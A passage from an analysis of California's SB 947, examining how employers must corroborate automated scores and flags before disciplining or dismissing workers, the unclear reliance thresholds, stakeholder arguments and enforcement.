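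A reviewer who repeats the calculation clears ten wrong flags and leaves 88 wrong flags and 36 correct ones. Only 29% of the remaining flags are then correct, the same share as after the hurried review described earlier. The reviewer may have worked carefully, and the employer can truthfully tell each employee that a person corroborated the output.

Predictions are even harder to corroborate. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the bill's union sponsors pointed to a Teramind product that can flag employees as likely to commit fraud, based on information such as their debts and spending. A reviewer could confirm that an employee has debts, but this would corroborate only the system's input and would not be evidence that she has committed fraud.

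Two arguments support a stricter reading of the duty. First, it requires a person to corroborate "the decision", not only the output. Confirming that 29 is less than 38 does not show that the employee deserves to lose her job. Second, the system may have collected more data than it used. If it holds recordings of the calls, a reviewer who listens to them is using data "collected" by the system and may well discover the long complaints. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because the same sentence lets the reviewer rely solely on the data behind the output, and the notice need only confirm that the reviewer corroborated that output.

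Sources outside the system can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the software prompts a warning in April and flags the same employee for dismissal in September. The reviewer finds the April warning in the employee's personnel file and treats it as corroboration, although the warning and the flag are both based on the same count of closed queries. An evaluation that a chatbot wrote from those figures would have the same defect, and the law lists both personnel files and managers' evaluations as acceptable support. In *Staub*, the disputed warning was also in the personnel file.

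### Solely, primarily or partly

SB 947 sets out three levels of reliance on an automated system but doesn't define any of them. An employer may not rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on it must corroborate the output, give notice and, on request, describe the data used. If the employer relies on it to a lesser degree, only the three general bans apply.

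If a manager approves a dismissal without opening the file, the employee can argue that the company relied solely on the software, and the company can reply that a manager made the final choice. The company broke the law whether its reliance was sole or primary, because nobody corroborated the decision.

Far more depends on the line between "primarily" and "partly". Suppose a company combines a software score (45%), a supervisor's rating (30%) and attendance (25%) on a scale from 1 to 5, and dismisses anyone whose total is below 3. An employee gets 2 from the software, 4 from her supervisor and 3 for attendance. Her total is 0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.85, and she loses her job. Whether the company primarily relied on the software depends on what the word means:

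- If an output has to carry more than half the weight, it did not, because the score counted for 45%.
- If the output only has to outweigh each other factor, it did.
- If the question is whether the score changed the result, it also did. With a 3 from the software, her total would have been 3.3.

A court could also treat the whole formula as the automated decision system. The company would then have relied solely on that system, unless the court considered the formula a calculator, which the law excludes. Most managers do not use fixed weights, so the question will usually be how much a score influenced the manager's thinking.

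The burden of proof helps here, because an employer that claims to have relied only partly on a score must prove it. Dated notes of an interview or of the calls a manager heard would be good evidence. But the provision appears to contain a drafting error. It applies when an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the August amendments replaced "deactivation" nearly everywhere else. An employer might therefore argue that the burden does not shift in dismissals. A court would probably reject this argument, because the same sentence requires proof about the "disciplinary or termination decision".

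A more serious weakness is that the employer is the first to judge how much it relied on a score. If it decides that the score played only a minor part, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that there was a score to dispute. Under SB 7, she would at least have known that the software was in use. Newsom reasonably objected to notices for harmless tools, but a short notice limited to systems that score or flag staff would have met that objection and still given workers a basis for asking questions.

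### Three cases

The call-centre company could reach a disciplinary decision in several ways, and SB 947 treats them very differently.

| | A flag leads straight to dismissal | A flag leads to a manager's inquiry | A chatbot words a warning from the manager's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an output of an automated decision system? | Yes, if the program does more than store or count | The same | The flag may be one; the draft probably is not |
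| How much does the employer rely on it? | Solely | Probably partly | Depends on what her notes rest on |
| Result | Illegal | Legal, probably without a notice | Legal if the notes record her own findings |

In the first case, the software flags the employee and the personnel system ends her employment overnight. If a manager instead confirms that the April figure is 29, dismisses her and sends the notice, the company can argue that it has complied. A minute's work may therefore make the difference between an illegal dismissal and an arguably legal one, even though the manager still knows nothing about the long complaints.

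In the second case, the manager listens to 20 calls, asks the employee what happened and finds that she has been cutting difficult customers off. The flag started the inquiry, but the manager based the warning on what the inquiry found. Managers should use flags this way, but it means the employee probably has no right to a description of her data, much as the fourth Uber driver lost the right to an explanation because someone had interviewed him. The company could easily send the notice anyway, since the manager has already done more than enough to corroborate the decision. The notice would protect the company if a court read "primarily" more broadly.

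The third case depends on whether the chatbot is an automated decision system. Such a system has to issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", and a page of prose is hardly simplified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also contrasts the predictive AI typical of such systems with generative AI, which produces detailed text. But the list of outputs is open-ended, and a sentence such as "has struggled to maintain productivity" classifies the employee just as a label would. The law also defines an output to include "conclusions", but that matters only if the program counts as an automated decision system.

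On the most sensible reading, whether a chatbot has made a recommendation depends on what the manager asked for. If she gives it her findings and her decision and it only writes them up, it has not recommended anything. If she asks what to do about a fall of nine queries a day and it suggests a final written warning, it has made a recommendation, and she may well have relied on it primarily. The law can therefore cover some uses of a chatbot and not others. A manager who writes down her proposed decision before drafting, as in the procedure described earlier, would have evidence of which kind of request she made.

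Her notes also need some basis other than the software's flag. If they only repeat the flag, including in prose written by a chatbot, the company may have relied primarily on it. She would then have to corroborate the flag and send the notice, even though she wrote the notes herself.

Another reason many performance documents will fall outside the law is that it applies to disciplinary and termination decisions but does not define "disciplinary". A formal warning surely qualifies. An ordinary review probably does not, and an improvement plan might or might not, since employers often present such plans as support. An employer could therefore use an uncorroborated score in a plan it calls coaching, then cite the plan months later to corroborate a dismissal.

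### The unions' case and the Chamber's

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that it would stop employers from outsourcing decisions about people's livelihoods to machines while still letting them use productive tools. The Senate committee's analysis supports this with the case of Diallo, a software developer. A laid-off manager had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system then shut off Diallo's access, and the company had him escorted from the building. His current manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

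The story illustrates why someone needs the power to stop a system, but SB 947 might not have helped Diallo. A program that closes accounts when a contract lapses follows a simple rule, and it may not produce what the law counts as a score, classification or recommendation. The unions also cite gig nurses, whose pay an app sets, and Amazon Flex drivers, but SB 947 doesn't cover these workers if they are independent contractors. The federation's strongest example is warehouse employees who are disciplined for missing targets, though a separate 2021 California law already restricts quotas that keep workers from taking breaks.

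The Chamber's coalition warned of high compliance costs and of lawsuits over "any misstep", even for the smallest employers. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the Chamber opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties. The coalition also argued that the bill was not tailored to people dismissed solely by automated tools, and that it would discourage tools that can reduce bias. A Senate floor analysis from the end of August quotes this argument in almost the same words as the April analysis, though the bill had changed a great deal since. The objection about tailoring fits the April draft much better than the final law, which applies mainly to discipline and dismissal.

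The worry about bias deserves more weight, since managers' own ratings are often unreliable. But SB 947 lets an employer keep using a fairer tool if someone corroborates its output before a dismissal. This costs little for an employer that would have investigated anyway, and more for one that had planned to save money by not investigating, which is the practice the law is meant to stop.

The coalition had a better argument about confidentiality. Under the April draft, an employer would have had to show the employee the evidence that corroborated the decision, which could have exposed colleagues who had spoken in confidence. The August amendments removed that duty. Letting employers withhold names would have protected witnesses and still allowed the employee to respond to the evidence.

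Local governments and schools objected that collective agreements already let their employees appeal personnel decisions. Uber and Lyft said the bill duplicated the privacy agency's regulations and conflicted with the appeal rules that California voters had approved for app-based drivers. Removing contractors from the bill settled most of the companies' complaint, but it excluded the workers who are most often dismissed by software.

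### Enforcement

The state's Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue. A court can award punitive damages and lawyers' fees in addition to a civil penalty of $500 per violation. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) also lists reinstatement among the possible remedies.

Employees themselves lost the right to sue under SB 947 in June. They might still try to recover penalties through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf over some Labor Code violations, but the bill does not mention that act. Most will probably depend on the Labor Commissioner, whose office mainly enforces wage and hour rules.

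The commissioner's office told legislators to expect as many as 4,000 complaints a year, and estimated that 285 extra investigations would cost about $5.1 million. That is roughly $18,000 per case, or 36 times the penalty for one violation. The office made these estimates when the bill still covered contractors, so the actual number of complaints may be much lower.

The penalty by itself is a weak deterrent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose corroborating a flag takes a manager half an hour and costs the employer $30. Suppose also that if the employer skips this step, half of the affected employees complain, and the commissioner investigates 285 of every 4,000 complaints. The expected penalty is 0.5 × (285 ÷ 4,000) × $500, or about $18 per flag, so an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by breaking the law. Reinstatement, punitive damages and legal fees make this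 not worth the risk for dismissals, but they are a much smaller threat for a written warning, where the employee has lost no pay.

CDF Labor Law, which represents employers, advises clients to list every system that scores, ranks or flags their staff, and to check whether vendors will supply the data they need to answer employees' requests. It also recommends that a trained person review any AI-assisted recommendation before discipline or dismissal and document the review. That goes further than SB 947, which requires corroboration only when the employer relies primarily on the system's output. The advice is still sound, because an employer that reviews every such case does not have to guess what a court will count as primary reliance.
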